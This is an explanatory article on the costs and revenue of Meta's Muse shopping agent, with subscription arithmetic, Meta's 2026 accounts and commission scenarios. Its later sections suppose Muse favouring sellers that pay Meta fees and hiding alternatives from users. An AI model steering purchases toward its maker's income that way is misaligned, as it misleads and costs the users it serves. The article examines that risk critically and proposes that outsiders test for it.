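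Letting agents exchange messages with shops directly could cut running costs further. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, which would let a user's agent deal with a shop's agent, according to Osmonbekov. If one exchange of messages replaced 30 looks at a web page, the agent would have far less to read. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects that agents will eventually stop navigating websites the way people do. But she expects businesses to adopt the protocol unevenly, because some don't want to give up direct contact with customers.

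In the earlier example, 20 errands a month would save a careful user about two hours. Running them for one person would cost $27.50 a month with Spark and $2.20 with Ember, before caching. Spark would cost more than a $20 subscription brings in. The subscription would cover Ember, but running Ember for a billion free users would cost about $27 billion a year.

If Meta counts Muse tokens as it counts tokens for developers, the $20 plan's limit of 500 million a week would be enough for about 460 of these errands, or 66 a day. Meta can offer such a high limit because few subscribers will come near it, much as a gym can sell more memberships than it could handle if everyone came at once.

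### What the companies' accounts show

The Information reported that OpenAI halved its forecast for 2025 agent revenue to $1.4 billion, so the earlier forecast was about $2.8 billion. Neither figure shows what OpenAI earned. The forecasts also can't have depended on ChatGPT agent alone. If all four million of its users at the peak had paid $20 a month for the agent alone, they would have brought in $960 million in a year. With fewer than a million users, the total would have been less than $240 million. OpenAI must have expected much of the money to come from other agents, presumably including those for programmers and companies.

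Meta's accounts contain little information about Muse's income. Meta's revenue was $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Veiga reported, and $63.1 billion of that came from advertising. Other revenue from its apps was $1.1 billion, mostly from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese report with a partial translation of the earnings call. The $1.1 billion may include Muse subscriptions, but Muse was available for only the last 23 days of the quarter.

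Meta put almost $35 billion into servers, data centres and other equipment in the quarter, or 54% of its revenue. 董 (2026) notes in *扎克伯格杀回来了，但Meta还没赢* that Meta's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $10.6 billion a year earlier to minus $2.1 billion. It was the first quarter of negative free cash flow since 2012. Meta expects to invest between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025.

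Muse accounts for at most part of this. Most of the drop in Meta's operating margin, from 40% to 20%, came from a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' use of its apps. Without that charge, the margin would have been about 35%. The new data centres also serve Meta's advertising and the models it sells to other companies. Meta doesn't say how much of the investment is for Muse, but 东方财富网 cites high computing costs as one reason Meta hasn't yet offered Muse worldwide.

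Subscriptions alone would barely affect these accounts. Suppose 5% of Muse's 10 million accounts pay $20 a month. That is close to the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who were paying when ChatGPT agent launched. The income would be:

10,000,000 × 0.05 × $20 × 12 = $120 million a year

At its third-quarter rate, Meta's revenue is $258 billion a year, so this would be about 0.05% of its revenue. Meta invested that 0.05% roughly every eight hours in the third quarter. For subscriptions to reach 1% of revenue at the same price and 5% share, Muse would need about 215 million accounts.

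Zuckerberg expects much more revenue from Muse. He said Meta's existing apps earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" per American user, and that Muse should "reach an even higher level over time" because of the shopping people already do through it. He later clarified that the figure for existing apps referred to people who also use Muse.

In the example above, subscriptions bring in an average of $12 a year per account. If a quarter of the accounts also made one $200 purchase every month and Meta kept 2%, that would add another $12. The total of $24 is far below several hundred dollars, and slightly less than the $27 a year that 20 errands a month would cost with Ember before caching.

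To earn $300 a year per user from commissions alone, Meta would need the average user to buy $15,000 worth of goods and services a year through Muse at a 2% commission, or $6,000 at 5%. Spending $6,000 is conceivable for someone who uses Muse for groceries, flights and furniture, but not yet for a typical user. Commissions on travel and insurance can be much higher than 5%, which would reduce the spending needed. Zuckerberg gave no commission rate in his prepared remarks.

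Sellers also have to agree to pay. Sunny K S points out that they will want to know which orders they wouldn't have received without Muse. A shop has little reason to pay $4 for a $200 order from a customer who would have bought anyway. Amazon, which blocks Muse, won't pay anything for now.

董 concludes that Meta has proved it can make a hit AI product, but not how much money the product can earn. Meta can afford to wait because its advertising business covers its costs. According to 东方财富网, Meta's AI products could begin to add revenue in 2027, but large-scale income would take longer.

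### When the agent earns money from the seller

An agent that chooses products for its user has a conflict of interest if sellers pay its maker. Suppose two shops sell equally good laptop chargers. The first shop charges $34 and pays Meta nothing, and the second charges $38 and pays Meta a 5% commission. The user is better off buying from the first, but Meta earns $1.90 only if Muse picks the second.

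Search engines have the same conflict, but they usually label ads and show other results beside them. An agent may show only the product it has chosen. The user could ask for alternatives or check other shops, but that uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. The risk is greatest for small purchases, which few people would bother to check.

Charging every shop the same percentage would remove Meta's incentive to prefer one shop over another, but Meta would still earn more from expensive products. At 2%, it would earn $6 on a $300 coat, $4 on a $200 coat, and nothing if Muse advised the user to repair an old coat. Shops might also raise their prices to cover the fee, including for customers who don't use an agent.

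Meta hasn't announced that fees will affect what Muse recommends, and users might leave if they learned that fees did. But Osmonbekov notes that if people let Muse find products for them, Meta gains more say over which sellers they discover and where they spend. A shop that refuses to pay could lose customers without knowing that Muse had evaluated it.

Meta has promised to keep Muse's conversations and stored data away from its ad systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, calls this promise a policy because nothing in the system makes the sharing impossible until the confidential version arrives. A company can change such a policy, and has more reason to do so if it needs the income.

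The promise also has exceptions. Zuckerberg told investors that people who want better personalised ads will be able to connect Muse to Meta's other apps. The number who do so could depend on how Meta asks. If the request is one of several during set-up, some people will agree without reading it, as they do with other approval requests.

Meta's ad systems may also receive information about a purchase from the shop. Many online shops send Meta records of their sales to measure how well their ads work. If a shop does this for an order that Muse placed, Meta's ad systems could receive a record that the user bought a pram, even though Muse never shared the conversation about it.

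None of these privacy rules would stop Muse from favouring a seller that pays a fee, because Muse makes the choice itself and needs no data from the ad systems to do so. The confidential version would hide the user's data from Meta, but Meta would still design the software that picks the charger. Outsiders could test for favouritism by giving Muse the same shopping requests before and after Meta introduces its fees and comparing the sellers and prices it chooses.
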